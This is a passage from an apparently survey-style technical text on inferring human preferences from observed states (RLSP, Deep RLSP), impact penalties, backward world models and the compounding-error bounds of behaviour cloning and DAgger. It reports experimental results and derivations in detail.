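Shah and colleagues report that performance falls no lower than the specified reward would achieve alone, and conclude that RLSP does no harm. This is a weak standard in the apple world, where the specified reward is zero. They also warn that the robustness may be limited to grid worlds. People make long plans with many parts, and a learner that assumes too short a horizon might infer a bad reward function from the result of a half-finished plan.

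### Inferring preferences or penalising change

The argument for inferring goals is that people usually ask a robot to do something because they want the world to change. In Shah and Krasheninnikov's example, a robot that Alice sends for coffee might buy a cup of coffee instead of making one if it has to minimise its impact, since making coffee affects the water and the coffee maker. They also argue that doing nothing often looks like a safe default because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so most changes make things worse. A penalty on change relies on that fact without identifying which parts of the arrangement anyone cares about. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) says that side-effect methods use inaction as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a value against which to judge performance.

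Unlike RLSP, a penalty can protect things that no one has needed to protect, such as the far-away vase. This matters if a robot works in places its owner never goes. RLSP also can't detect preferences for conditions that humans didn't bring about, such as air with oxygen in it.

Since 2019 researchers have refined the penalties too. Attainable utility preservation, which *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) builds on, penalises actions that greatly change how well the robot could pursue a set of other goals. The 2026 method replaces the fixed penalty weight with one it adjusts during operation, which gives formal guarantees on how often violations occur. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) penalises only negative changes, measured against what would have happened if the agent had skipped its latest action. This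 is closer to what Shah and Krasheninnikov wanted, but the agent judges which changes are negative by its own imagined value functions, which may not match Alice's.

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) found early results for impact penalties promising for some types of side effects but judged that important challenges remained. According to *AI Agents Should be Regulated Based on the Extent of Their Autonomous Operations* (2025), such measures still apply only to fairly simple environments such as grid worlds, partly because they require the agent to observe the state.

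RLSP has the same problem of scale, and needs hand-written features as well as known dynamics. Shah and colleagues call their worlds proofs of concept, and the results are best read that way. The researchers used a single layout for each world, wrote the reward function that represents Alice's preferences, and chose features that include everything she cares about. The table therefore shows that the inference can work when its assumptions hold, but not how often they would hold in a house. Lindner and Shah later returned to these worlds with an algorithm that learns its models.

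Adding the inferred reward to the specified reward is also a makeshift solution. If Alice's room is messy, the inferred reward won't favour tidying it, even if she has asked the robot to tidy. Shah and colleagues also tried centring the prior on the specified reward weights instead. This looks more principled, but it assumes that Alice's own weights probably resemble the ones she gave the robot, when she is probably giving it a task because she wants something to be different. The two approaches performed similarly, and addition was, if anything, slightly more robust. A better approach might separate what Alice was doing, such as walking to the black door, from what she wanted to leave undisturbed, and have the robot keep only the second part. Shah and Krasheninnikov suggest learning that part from many people who have different tasks but all prefer vases to stay intact.

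### Household robots that learn from the state of a room

Recent work on household robots uses similar evidence on a more realistic scale, but it mostly matches patterns instead of simulating the past. Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025), in *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, had 72 people arrange household objects on pantry shelves, in fridges and in similar places. Their system, ContextSortLM, uses a large language model to write rules that describe a person's earlier arrangements, then places new objects according to those rules and the objects already there. On average, it put 59% of objects on the surface the person had chosen. In unfamiliar kinds of environment, a method that used only the current arrangement put 31% on the chosen surface.

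In *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, Collin and Ayub (2026) reached 61% on the same benchmark. They trained a small model for each user to learn which objects tend to go together and where, and passed uncertain cases to a language model. Accuracy was 39% on a synthetic benchmark with whole rooms, where the right decision is sometimes to leave an object unplaced.

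These systems don't need hand-written features or a model of the room's dynamics, and Ramachandruni and Chernova tested theirs on arrangements by real people. But the systems don't model how objects got where they are. Ramachandruni and Chernova note that a stray placement, such as a coffee mug left in the fridge, can distort their system's estimate of the person's preferences. A learner with a model of the person's actions could allow for the possibility that the mug was left there by mistake.

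Other systems rely on evidence besides the room. *Explaining Why Things Go Where They Go* (Meng and Carreno-Medrano, 2025) describes arrangements by four factors, including convenience and whether items belong to the same task, so its model resembles RLSP's weighted features more closely. However, its planner uses preferences taken from participants, not from a reconstruction of how the room came about. *Inferring the Unspoken* (2025) infers preferences from a few demonstrations and an instruction. In *Multimodal Large Language Models for Real-Time Situated Reasoning* (2026), a small robot uses a language model to judge from a picture of the room whether to clean, wait or return to its dock.

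In *Time-Reversed Imaging*, Bacca, Conteras and colleagues (2026) reconstruct past events but do not try to infer what the person wanted. They recorded 100 scenes in which someone sat down, touched or moved something, or spilled a liquid, and then photographed the traces with ordinary, thermal and ultraviolet cameras. Thirty seconds after the event, GPT-5 named the right action 88.4% of the time. The thermal and ultraviolet images help because an ordinary photograph fits too many possible pasts. Bacca and colleagues try to identify the past that actually happened, whereas RLSP would average over the possible ones. Their system can detect that someone has just been sitting on a chair, but a robot would need a model of that person's choices to work out whether to put the chair away.

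## Simulating backwards with learned models

RLSP stores numbers for every possible state, so it can't handle a robot whose joints can take any angle. Deep RLSP, which Lindner and Shah published in 2021, samples likely pasts instead of summing over all of them. The learner starts from the observed state and works backwards one step at a time, guessing which action the demonstrator just took and which state she took it in.

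Lindner and Shah tested the method mainly in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, on robots such as the half-cheetah, a flat runner with one front leg and one back leg. The demonstrator is a trained policy, not a person. In one test, it makes the half-cheetah balance on its front leg, and the learner has to reproduce the behaviour from a single state. That state includes each joint's speed as well as its position, so it holds more information than a photograph.

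### Guessing the previous step

In these worlds the next state depends only on the current state and action. Once the learner knows the state at one moment, later states therefore tell it nothing more about how that moment came about, and it can build up a past step by step:

$$p(\text{past} \mid s_0,\theta) = \prod_{t=-T}^{-1} p(a_t \mid s_{t+1},\theta)\; p(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1},\theta)$$

The inverse policy, $p(a_t \mid s_{t+1},\theta)$, gives the action that probably led to a state. The inverse environment dynamics, $p(s_t \mid a_t, s_{t+1},\theta)$, give the state in which that action was taken. The learner draws an action from the inverse policy, uses it to predict the previous state, and repeats this $T$ times. Most researchers instead use "inverse dynamics" for a model that gives the action linking two known states.

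The inverse policy depends on where Alice tends to be as well as on her policy. Suppose she can reach a square only by stepping right from square A or left from square B, and from either one she takes that step half the time. If she is at A three times as often as at B, the step that brought her to the square was to the right with probability 0.75, rather than the 0.5 you would get from her policy alone.

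### How Deep RLSP learns

Training goes as follows:

1. A random policy moves the robot around in the simulator, and the learner records the results.
2. The learner trains a variational autoencoder on these records. This is a neural network that encodes a state as a list of numbers and then tries to reconstruct the state from them. The 30 numbers serve as the features $\phi(s)$, and the reward is again a weighted sum of features.
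3. It trains a second network on the same kind of data to predict the previous state from the current state and the previous action. These are the inverse environment dynamics.
4. It trains a forward policy for its current guess at the weights. Lindner and Shah used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm that also rewards randomness, so the policy approximates a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator.
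5. It trains the inverse policy. The forward policy chooses actions in stored states, the simulator supplies the results, and the inverse policy learns to recover each action from its result.
6. It simulates backwards from the observed state and adds up the features along each trajectory.
7. It simulates forwards from the states where the backward trajectories ended, and adds up the features again.
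8. It subtracts the forward totals from the backward totals, moves the weights a little in the direction of the difference, and returns to step 4.

The last three steps estimate the gradient:

$$\nabla_\theta \ln p(s_0 \mid \theta) \approx \mathbb{E}_{\text{backward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s_t)\Big] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{forward}}\Big[\sum_t \phi(s'_t)\Big]$$

In the two-route room with the intact vase, the estimate matches the exact calculation. Every backward trajectory follows the safe route, so it contains 0 broken vases. At $w = 0$, a forward simulation breaks the vase half the time, for an average of 0.5 broken vases. The difference is −0.5, so the weight on broken vases falls. The two totals differ even though both come from the same policy, because only the backward trajectories have to end with an intact vase.

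As in RLSP, the difference shrinks as the weight falls but never reaches zero, and Deep RLSP has no prior to limit how far the weight falls. In practice, the weight stops falling because training ends. In the MuJoCo tests, Lindner and Shah's settings allowed at most about 100 updates, each changing the weights by 0.01 times the gradient.

The estimate leaves out the exact gradient's correction for luck. Lindner and Shah dropped it because it takes a lot of computation and averages to zero, but it does so only over many observed states, not over the possible pasts of a single one. In the earlier example where the riskier route knocks over the vase one time in ten, a robot that finds the vase intact would compute a gradient of −0.05 at $w = 0$, nearly 20 times the exact one. The half-cheetah is largely unaffected because MuJoCo involves almost no chance, but chance plays a much larger part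 in a house.

### Fixed features, short horizons and an unknown start

If the learner used a neural network for the whole reward function, it would probably learn the useless reward described earlier, which favours only the observed state. The gradient raises the reward of states on the backward trajectories and lowers the reward of states on the forward ones, and the observed state is the only one that all the backward trajectories share.

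Deep RLSP avoids this by fixing its features before it uses the observed state. But an autoencoder keeps whatever helps it reconstruct states, which may not be what the demonstrator cares about. In the grid worlds, the purple door is a location like any other, so Lindner and Shah didn't expect the autoencoder to give it a distinct feature and went back to hand-written features there.

The horizon starts at one step and grows to ten. The learner lengthens it when the gradient becomes small, or after ten updates at the latest. Lindner and Shah found this gradual increase crucial because errors compound in a backward simulation, where each guessed state is the starting point for the next guess. Short backward and forward trajectories are also easier to make consistent because they have less room to vary.

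This schedule is possible only because Deep RLSP, unlike RLSP, does not use information about when and where the demonstrator started. Using it would have required Lindner and Shah to train the backward models only on trajectories with the right starting states and exactly the right length. They trained on all the movement data they had, so that the training data would include the kinds of states the models are applied to in use. Deep RLSP also works when the starting state is unknown, and a wrong horizon harms it less than it harms RLSP.

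The apple basket example shows the effect of this loss. RLSP was given that the basket was empty when Alice started, which implied that somebody had filled it. Without that information, a backward model could simulate a past in which Alice stood for ten steps next to a basket that already held two apples. If the forward policy also keeps her still from there, the two feature totals are equal, the gradient is zero and the learner infers that Alice wanted to do nothing. Lindner and Shah warn of this outcome but did not observe it in their tests.

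Another version restores some of the information by giving more weight to backward trajectories that end near a plausible starting state, as measured by the angle between the two states' vectors. This weighting made no difference in the grid worlds and no consistent difference in MuJoCo. For example, the score for running forwards from 50 observed states rose from 6,078 to 7,657, but one of the hopping scores fell from 2,998 to 1,544.

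### Tests against a much simpler method

Deep RLSP with hand-written features produced the desired behaviour in every grid world where exact RLSP had. Lindner and Shah combined the inferred reward with the specified one by raising the inferred reward's weight from zero until the robot's behaviour changed. They could do this because they knew the specified reward alone would lead to bad behaviour.

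For comparison, they removed the simulated past altogether. This ablation, called AverageFeatures, rewards the robot for being in states whose features resemble those of the observed state:

$$\theta = \frac{\phi(s_0)}{\lVert \phi(s_0) \rVert}$$

If there are several observed states, this method averages their features. It fails in some of the grid worlds because it can't distinguish what Alice did from what happened to be there. In the battery world, it infers that the robot should not use up batteries. In the apple world, the robot picks apples but avoids the furthest tree, because the method also rewards it for staying where it was. In the vase room, the method ignores broken vases because the observed state has none. Lindner and Shah think that a feature for the number of intact vases would probably have fixed this.

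For MuJoCo, they trained an expert on each task's true reward function and sampled 1, 10 or 50 states from its behaviour. They then trained a new policy on the reward function that Deep RLSP inferred from these states, and scored that policy with the true reward function. They compared Deep RLSP with GAIL for lack of a closer alternative, although GAIL also received the action taken in each observed state and the state that followed. The table gives averages over three training runs, with results from 1, 10 and 50 states in that order.

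| Task | Expert | Deep RLSP | AverageFeatures | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum, balance | 1,000 | 303 / 335 / 339 | 6 / 3 / 6 | 1,000 / 1,000 / 1,000 |
| Half-cheetah, run forwards | 13,236 | 4,591 / 6,917 / 6,078 | 6,466 / 6,245 / 4,504 | −288 / −296 / −54 |
| Half-cheetah, run backwards | 13,361 | 5,730 / 7,917 / 7,588 | 12,443 / 12,829 / 11,616 | −335 / −283 / 2,113 |
| Hopper, a fall ends the run | 3,274 | 68 / 47 / 72 | 99 / 159 / 65 | 991 / 813 / 501 |
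| Hopper, a fall costs reward | 3,363 | 1,850 / 2,998 / 1,667 | 2,537 / 3,103 / 2,078 | 990 / 784 / 508 |

Deep RLSP learned to run in both directions, scoring roughly a third to three-fifths of the expert's return, which is an achievement for a method that saw so little of the expert. But AverageFeatures did far better at running backwards. From one state it scored 12,443, or 93% of the expert's return, while Deep RLSP scored 5,730, or 43%. AverageFeatures had the higher average in nine of the table's fifteen comparisons, although three runs are too few to settle the closer ones. AverageFeatures' score of 6,466 for running forwards from one state has a standard error of 3,343.

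Lindner and Shah's explanation is that a single state specifies running very well. That seems right, since the state includes velocities. If a state shows something moving backwards fast, a robot can learn that it should do the same without working out how that state came about. On these tasks, simulating the past added computation and usually lowered the score. Running is therefore weak evidence that simulating the past is useful, even though Deep RLSP's most impressive numbers come from it.

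On the pendulum, AverageFeatures fails completely and GAIL succeeds in every run. Deep RLSP's averages are about 300, with standard errors almost as large (299 for the average of 303). Each average comes from three runs whose scores can't be negative, so this happens only when one run accounts for nearly all of the total score. In each case, then, one run balanced the pole for most or all of the episode and the other two dropped it almost at once.

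The pendulum also needed extra data, because under random control it falls too quickly to provide balanced states for training the inverse environment dynamics. For this task only, Lindner and Shah supplemented the initial training data with recordings of an expert balancing the pendulum. The learner therefore had much more information than the one observed state in the table, but it still failed in two out of three runs.

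The hopper, a one-legged robot, shows how much results can depend on the scoring method. Deep RLSP's policies looked reasonable on video but scored below 100, because they hopped and then fell over, which ended the run. GAIL scored up to 991 with policies that stood still or fell slowly. Lindner and Shah then rescored all the policies in a version where a fall costs reward but doesn't end the run, and Deep RLSP's scores rose to between 1,667 and 2,998. The second test is a fairer measure of hopping, but they introduced it after seeing the first results, and AverageFeatures still scored higher than Deep RLSP on it.

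Lindner and Shah tried another ablation, Waypoints, which rewards the robot for resembling whichever observed state is closest. It did badly on most tasks, scoring −80 on running backwards when given ten states. Its best result was 1,612 on the hopper with 50 states, close to Deep RLSP's 1,667.

### Balancing and jumping

Simulating the past is more useful for behaviour that a single state describes less directly. Lindner and Shah used DADS, an algorithm that discovers varied behaviours without a reward function, to generate skills for the half-cheetah. They kept the two that weren't a form of running. In one, the robot balances on its front leg while moving slowly forward, and in the other it makes big leaps.

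These skills have no true reward function, so Lindner and Shah compared videos of the learned policies with videos of the originals. From one state, Deep RLSP learned the balancing skill fairly well. Its half-cheetah got onto its front leg and moved forward in small jumps, though less steadily than the original. It sometimes dropped back onto its feet or fell on its back, and its head sometimes touched the ground. Observing more states made little difference. After training on one transition, GAIL's half-cheetah used its head as well as its front leg to balance, and hardly moved forward. After 10 or 50 transitions, it didn't balance at all.

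When Deep RLSP learned jumping from one state, the half-cheetah hopped erratically. With 10 states the jumps were slightly bigger, and with 50 they matched the original fairly closely. Lindner and Shah suspect that a balancing state is more informative than a jumping one, because its low joint speeds rule out a flip passing through the same pose. A half-cheetah in mid-air could be in the middle of many different jumps. GAIL also did reasonably well, and with 50 transitions its jumps were slightly smoother than Deep RLSP's.

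AverageFeatures and Waypoints produced nothing like either skill. This is the best evidence in the paper for simulating the past, but it covers only two skills on one simulated body, and the researchers judged the results themselves from videos. To find an objective measure, they trained a small network to distinguish short clips of a learned policy from clips of the original, assuming that this would be harder for good imitations. The differences were small, and the measure didn't identify the ablations that were obviously bad on video, so Lindner and Shah rejected it.

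### What didn't work

Lindner and Shah tried horizons of up to 30 steps and got worse results than with ten. When they inspected the backward simulations by hand, those of up to ten steps looked reasonable, but errors grew significantly beyond that. They think the short horizon also explains why the balancing half-cheetah falls. A learner that simulates only the last ten steps gets little information about what should happen over a longer stretch.

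Deep RLSP also depends on a simulator that gives the correct result of each action. When Lindner and Shah replaced it with a forward model trained on the initial data, the learned policies didn't transfer to the real environment. Policies trained in a more elaborate model, which learned its own compressed states, worked in that model but failed outside it. Deep RLSP therefore learns the models it uses to simulate backward but, like RLSP, still needs known dynamics to simulate forward.

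Another problem is the inferred reward. For the skills, Lindner and Shah showed the policies that Deep RLSP learned while inferring the reward, with limited training after each update of the weights. When they trained a policy on the final reward function for much longer, the results were significantly worse. The jumping half-cheetah moved very erratically, and the balancing one fell over or did forward flips.

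A likely reason is that the gradient lowers the reward only for things the forward policy does. A half-trained policy never does flips, so training never lowers the reward for them, and a stronger policy can then learn that flips earn a high reward. In early tests, more policy training between updates did reduce the gap, but Lindner and Shah didn't have the resources to run the full method that way. The failure matters because reuse is a main reason to infer a reward function. In these tests the inferred reward was useful for training one particular policy, but poorly suited to training another robot.

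Two smaller changes didn't help either. An inverse environment dynamics model that could predict several possible previous states did no better than one that predicted a single state, probably because MuJoCo is nearly deterministic. Retraining the inverse dynamics model and the features on new data during the run sometimes made results much worse, because the features changed while other networks relied on them.

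Lindner and Shah found the backward models hard to train well, and wrote in an article for a general audience that the approach was unlikely to work for much bigger environments or real robots. The demonstrator and learner in their tests also had the same kind of body, so the learner could use the inferred policy directly. A household robot would have to turn what it inferred about Alice into its own actions. Lindner and Shah hoped that better learned models of the world would remove the main obstacle.

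### Tracing the past when the dynamics are known

*Inferring the Future by Imagining the Past* (2023) describes an algorithm that uses information about the starting state, which Deep RLSP had dropped. Like Deep RLSP, it works backwards from one observed state, but it uses known dynamics and borrows its methods from computer graphics, where programs trace light from the camera back to the light source.

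The algorithm favours predecessors that were likely to lead to the current state, then reweights the path to correct for this. Suppose Alice could have come from one of two squares, and would have made the step with probability 0.6 from the first and 0.2 from the second. If the algorithm picks these squares with probabilities 0.75 and 0.25, it multiplies the path's weight by 0.6/0.75 or 0.2/0.25. Both equal 0.8, the sum of the two step probabilities, so either choice gives the right answer. If it picked them with other probabilities, individual estimates would vary, but their average would still be right. Deep RLSP does not correct its backward models this way, so their errors directly affect the gradient.

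A weighted coin toss at each step determines whether the path goes further back, so nobody has to specify a horizon. Another correction makes up for the paths cut short. Each path's weight also includes the probability that Alice started where the path ends, and the method allows for the possibility that she was still on her way when the robot saw her. With ten samples per goal, the method gave results comparable to those the older method got with over 300,000. Its inferences correlated strongly with those of 200 people who looked at the same scenes.

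These improvements rely on exact probabilities for every step and a list of possible goals that the algorithm can check one by one. The main tests used grids of up to eight by eight squares and a set of six letter blocks. The algorithm fixes Deep RLSP's handling of time and starting states, but it does so in small environments with known probabilities, the kind Deep RLSP was designed to move beyond.

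### How accurate backward simulation has become

Learned models still perform poorly in long simulations in either direction. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) lists compounding errors as an open problem in the field, especially severe where robots make a lot of contact with objects. *Looking Backward* (2024) describes a 2023 method that generates training trajectories with a backward model. The method's performance depended heavily on the quality of that model, and its developers had tested it only in fairly simple mazes.

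*LeHami* (Yalovetzky, Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) reports some of the clearest numbers on step-by-step backward simulation. Its model learns from video of simple mechanical systems and is designed so that every step can be undone. It splits each state into a position-like part and a momentum-like part. Each step changes the momentum by half the effect of the force, uses the new momentum to change the position, and then changes the momentum again by the other half of the force's effect, computed at the new position.

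Each update changes either the position or the momentum by an amount that depends only on the other, so the model can recalculate that amount and subtract it. Suppose a weight on a spring has position 1 and momentum 0, the force equals minus the position, and the time step is 0.1. The momentum first changes to −0.05, then the position changes to 0.995, and then the momentum changes again to −0.09975. To reverse the step, the model uses the force at 0.995 to recover the momentum of −0.05, uses that momentum to recover the position of 1, and uses the force at that position to recover the momentum of 0. In LeHami, a neural network supplies the force, and the reversal works even if the network has learned the wrong force.

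Yalovetzky and colleagues tested this on two simulated pendulums, one swinging freely and one driven by a motor. They started from a frame in the middle of an unseen recording, ran the model backwards, and compared the result with the true earlier frames. For the driven pendulum, they gave the model the recorded motor actions. The table shows average errors, in radians for angle and radians per second for speed. The numbers in brackets are the errors from guessing without a model, either that nothing has changed or that the pendulum is at its average, whichever is better.

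| Steps back | Free pendulum, angle | Driven pendulum, angle | Driven pendulum, speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.057 (0.251) | 0.074 (0.242) | 0.452 (0.669) |
| 5 | 0.206 (1.196) | 0.332 (1.041) | 1.575 (2.382) |
| 10 | 0.446 (1.299) | 0.506 (1.025) | 1.895 (2.361) |
| 20 | 0.507 (1.054) | 0.684 (1.004) | 2.343 (2.282) |

At least for pendulums, the angle is about as accurate backwards as forwards. For the free pendulum, the error is 0.456 radians after ten forward steps and 0.446 after ten backward steps. But errors still compound. The backward error grows from 0.057 radians (about 3 degrees) to 0.446 (about 26 degrees), and after 20 steps the estimate of the driven pendulum's speed is slightly worse than guessing the average.

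Reversible steps suit pendulums without friction. With friction, different pasts can lead to the same state, since a pendulum at rest could have started from almost any height. A model with reversible steps can't represent this because it never merges two states. Yalovetzky and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't follow systems with heavy friction, and they list contact between objects as future work. A half-cheetah's feet hit the ground at every stride, so LeHami doesn't yet solve the problem that Lindner and Shah faced.

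*Round-Trip Consistency* (Scheinker, 2026) deals with systems that do lose energy, including magnetised fluids. Scheinker trained one diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators, to step forwards or backwards depending on a switch. The backward step is a statistical guess at the earlier state, so the physics doesn't have to be reversible. He also runs the model $i$ steps forward and then $i$ steps back, and uses the distance between the starting and final states to estimate how far to trust the forward simulation.

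On new fluid simulations, a formula based on this distance predicted the true error to within a factor of 1.14 in 68% of cases. A small distance is no guarantee, because a backward model that maps different states to the same past can hide a mistake. Scheinker derives a limit on how much it can hide:

$$\sqrt{\text{true error}} \le \sqrt{2}\,\mu^{-i}\left(\sqrt{\text{round-trip error}} + \delta_i\right)$$

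Here $\delta_i$ is the backward model's error when it starts from true data, and $\mu$ measures how well the model keeps different states apart. If a backward step can shrink the distance between two states by 10%, then $\mu$ is 0.9 and the limit is about 2.9 times looser after ten steps.

Deep RLSP could use a similar check in the opposite order. The learner would simulate a past, then run its actions forwards in the simulator to see whether they lead to the observed state. Lindner and Shah used the simulator in a similar way to correct the single-step transitions they stored as training data, but they did not use it to filter whole pasts. Such a check would catch impossible pasts, but it could not show which possible past had happened, or which was most likely for a demonstrator with particular goals.

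Better physics doesn't help Deep RLSP make that choice between possible pasts. LeHami needs a record of the actions, which an observed state doesn't include, and Scheinker's model has no actions at all. *AI in a vat* (2025) shows substantial formal limits on which world models can run in reverse. It defines a more general alternative, a probability distribution over past states, but this also requires a record of actions and their results.

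Learning to predict backwards can help even when the model isn't used to reconstruct a past. In *Σ-LeWM*, Zu, Przystupa and colleagues (2026) trained a robot's world model to predict the previous state and the action taken, as well as the next state. This raised success on one simulated manipulation benchmark from 57.7% to 80.7%, but made no difference on another. The extra predictions only shape the model's features during training, and the robot plans with the forward model alone. Bacca and colleagues do reconstruct the past, but in one jump to a chosen number of seconds earlier. This keeps errors from compounding, but gives the learner no sequence of actions to imitate.

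A driven pendulum can reach the same angle and speed after one strong push two seconds ago or after a series of weak ones. Both histories are consistent with a perfect model of the pendulum, so the learner also needs an inverse policy to decide between them. It can get one only by assuming something about how the demonstrator chooses her actions.

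## Behaviour cloning and the growth of its errors

Behaviour cloning needs no assumption about how the demonstrator chooses her actions. Alice can be careful, careless or superstitious, and the learner copies what she did without inferring her reasons. Cloning also needs almost none of what RLSP must be given in advance: the room's dynamics, a list of features, the horizon and Alice's starting state. It requires no simulator and no practice by the robot. Researchers can use networks and training methods that already work well elsewhere, and can often improve a poor result by collecting more demonstrations. The same objective, applied to text, trains language models to predict the next word.

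Behaviour cloning needs demonstrations with recorded actions. Gavenski, Meneguzzi and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Survey of Imitation Learning Methods, Environments and Metrics* that such datasets are uncommon in the real world and expensive to create. The better-known problem with behaviour cloning is compounding error.

### How small mistakes add up

Take a task of 100 steps and a cloned policy with a 1% chance, at each step, of doing something Alice wouldn't have done. If a single mistake takes the robot somewhere no demonstration covers, and it never finds its way back, it is still on course after $t$ steps with probability $0.99^t$. The expected number of steps off course is

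$$\sum_{t=1}^{100}\left(1-0.99^{t}\right)\approx 37$$

A robot that recovers at once spends 1 step off course on average, and one that needs five steps to recover spends nearly 5. The error rate on Alice's data is 1% in all three cases. We can't tell from her data which case applies, because she never made the robot's mistakes and so never had to recover from them.

For the robot that never recovers, errors grow faster than the length of the task. Doubling the task from 100 to 200 steps raises the expected number of errors from 37 to 114. With an error rate of 0.1%, the same change raises it from 4.9 to 18.8, nearly four times as many.

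Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved a bound that grows in this way, with the square of the horizon. They assume that each step costs between 0 and 1, and that the learner disagrees with the demonstrator with probability $\epsilon$ in the states she visits. Over $T$ steps, the learner's expected total cost $J(\pi)$ and the demonstrator's $J(\pi^*)$ then satisfy

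$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + T^2\epsilon$$

The chance that the learner has made a mistake by any given step is at most $T\epsilon$, and a mistake can add to its loss on any of the $T$ steps. Multiplying the two gives a bound of $T^2\epsilon$, which is 10 for an error rate of 0.1% over 100 steps. This is about twice the exact value of 4.9 because the bound uses the final step's risk for every step.

Some problems come close to the bound. In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) cite a sequence-prediction example in which the learner predicts each output from the previous one. Their formula for the expected number of mistakes matches a yes-or-no sequence in which one mistake makes the following outputs wrong until a second mistake cancels it. A predictor that is wrong 1% of the time when given the correct previous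 output gets about 29 of 100 outputs wrong when it has to use its own previous output instead.

### Asking the demonstrator for corrections

The obvious remedy is to show the learner what to do after a mistake. One of Ross and Bagnell's algorithms trains a separate policy for each time step, in order, so that each policy learns from the states that the earlier ones lead to. This is impractical for long tasks. DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and Bagnell developed with Gordon, trains a single policy instead:

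1. Alice demonstrates the task, and the learner clones her.
2. The robot acts with its current policy and records the states it reaches, including those it reached by mistake.
3. Alice labels each of these states with the action she would have taken there.
4. The learner adds the labelled states to all its earlier data, trains a new policy and returns to step 2.

After the last round, the learner keeps the policy that did best in validation. Alice can share control during the early rounds, since a policy trained on little data may make mistakes that lead to states later policies never visit. But Ross and colleagues report that giving the learner full control after the first round often works best.

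Their guarantee depends on a number $u$, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if Alice takes over immediately afterwards:

$$J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + uT\epsilon_N + O(1)$$

Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest average error that any single policy available to the learner can achieve on the states visited over $N$ rounds, and the last term is a constant. The number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to $uT$. The guarantee assumes unlimited data in each round, but a version for limited data needs only more rounds. For a task of 100 steps, if $u$ is 5 and $\epsilon_N$ is 1%, the middle term is 5, while Ross and Bagnell's bound for plain cloning at the same error rate is 100.

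This only helps if mistakes are easy to correct. A wrong turn in the corridor may add a few steps, but nobody can mend a broken vase. If the penalty is 0.5 per step, a vase that breaks at the start of a 100-step task adds a penalty of 50 however well Alice steers afterwards, so $u$ is at least 50 and most of the advantage disappears. DAgger's policy also has to be right in a wider variety of states than Alice visits, so $\epsilon_N$ may well be higher than the $\epsilon$ of a policy that only has to match her demonstrations.

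Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on steering a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, with a human as the demonstrator, and on Super Mario Bros., with a near-optimal planner. It outperformed earlier approaches on both, but it requires the demonstrator to stay available and judge what she would do in situations she would never have got into. In the setting RLSP addresses, Alice has already left the room. Some other methods use backward models to generate recovery data without her.

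### When a longer task costs nothing extra

For over a decade, the quadratic bound was a standard argument against cloning. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that it is too pessimistic for cloning with the usual logarithmic penalty. They assume that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that her policy is one of those the learner can represent. If the total reward lies between 0 and $R$, and the learner chooses from $|\Pi|$ policies after $n$ demonstrations, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

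$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \le \frac{8R\,\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $J$ now stands for expected total reward instead of cost. The horizon doesn't appear. With 1,000 candidate policies, 1,000 demonstrations and $\delta = 0.05$, the learner loses at most 8.5% of $R$, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof looks at whole trajectories instead of single steps. Until the learner first disagrees with Alice, it can only be in states that she could have reached by the same actions. So the chance that they disagree at some point is the same whether one follows the learner or checks its policy against Alice's own walks. Foster and colleagues assume the worst case after the first disagreement, which is losing all of $R$. Training then only has to make a trajectory with no disagreements likely, and the chance of any disagreement falls in proportion to $1/n$.

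This is consistent with the earlier calculation of 37 steps off course, which kept the error rate at 1% per step. Foster and colleagues instead keep the number of demonstrations fixed, so longer demonstrations provide more examples. Fifty walks of 1,000 steps contain ten times as many examples as fifty walks of 100. If mistakes are scattered evenly, an error rate of 1% on the short walks should correspond to about 0.1% on the long ones. The chance of finishing without a mistake is then about 37% for both, since $0.99^{100}$ and $0.999^{1000}$ are nearly equal.

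If Alice earns reward at every step, $R$ grows with the horizon, so the possible loss grows too, but linearly instead of quadratically. Foster and colleagues prove that no algorithm can improve on this in general, even one that can ask the demonstrator for corrections, and even when a single mistake reduces the reward only slightly.

The result has conditions that a real robot may not meet:

- **The learner has to use the same rule throughout the task.** If it has 1,000 candidate rules for each of 100 steps and chooses separately at each step, the logarithm in the bound is about 66 times larger, and so is the number of demonstrations the bound requires. Asking for corrections does help here.
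- **The demonstrator must not act at random.** A Boltzmann-rational Alice does. The loss may then shrink only with $1/\sqrt{n}$, so halving it takes four times as many demonstrations. When every step carries reward, the number of demonstrations can again grow with the square of the horizon, and this holds even for methods that can query her. Linear growth returns if no single choice changes her expected total by much.
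- **The learner has to be able to represent her policy.** If Alice reacts to something the robot's camera can't see, some error $\epsilon$ will remain however long she demonstrates. For the version of cloning that just counts mismatched actions, the loss can then be as large as $RT\epsilon$, which is $T^2\epsilon$ when every step carries reward.

Corrections can also help for reasons unrelated to the horizon. Foster and colleagues construct a two-step task in which the demonstrator's first move follows a very complicated random pattern, but a simple second move makes up for any bad first move. A cloner has to learn the pattern, while DAgger can skip it and learn the second move from a few episodes. They admit the example is contrived, but people's behaviour probably contains a lot of detail that isn't worth copying.

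They also tested cloning with demonstrators that were themselves neural networks. Each learner had the same architecture as its demonstrator but started from random weights, so it could represent the demonstrator's policy. They scaled the rewards to keep the total range constant as the horizon (the length of the task) grew. On Walker2d, a simulated two-legged walker, the loss relative to the demonstrator didn't depend on the horizon. In the Atari game Beamrider, it fell slightly as the horizon grew. On a task of closing brackets in the right order, the loss grew, but so did the complexity of the network needed to do the task. The tests support the theory, though they were designed to satisfy its main condition.

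### Actions on a continuous scale

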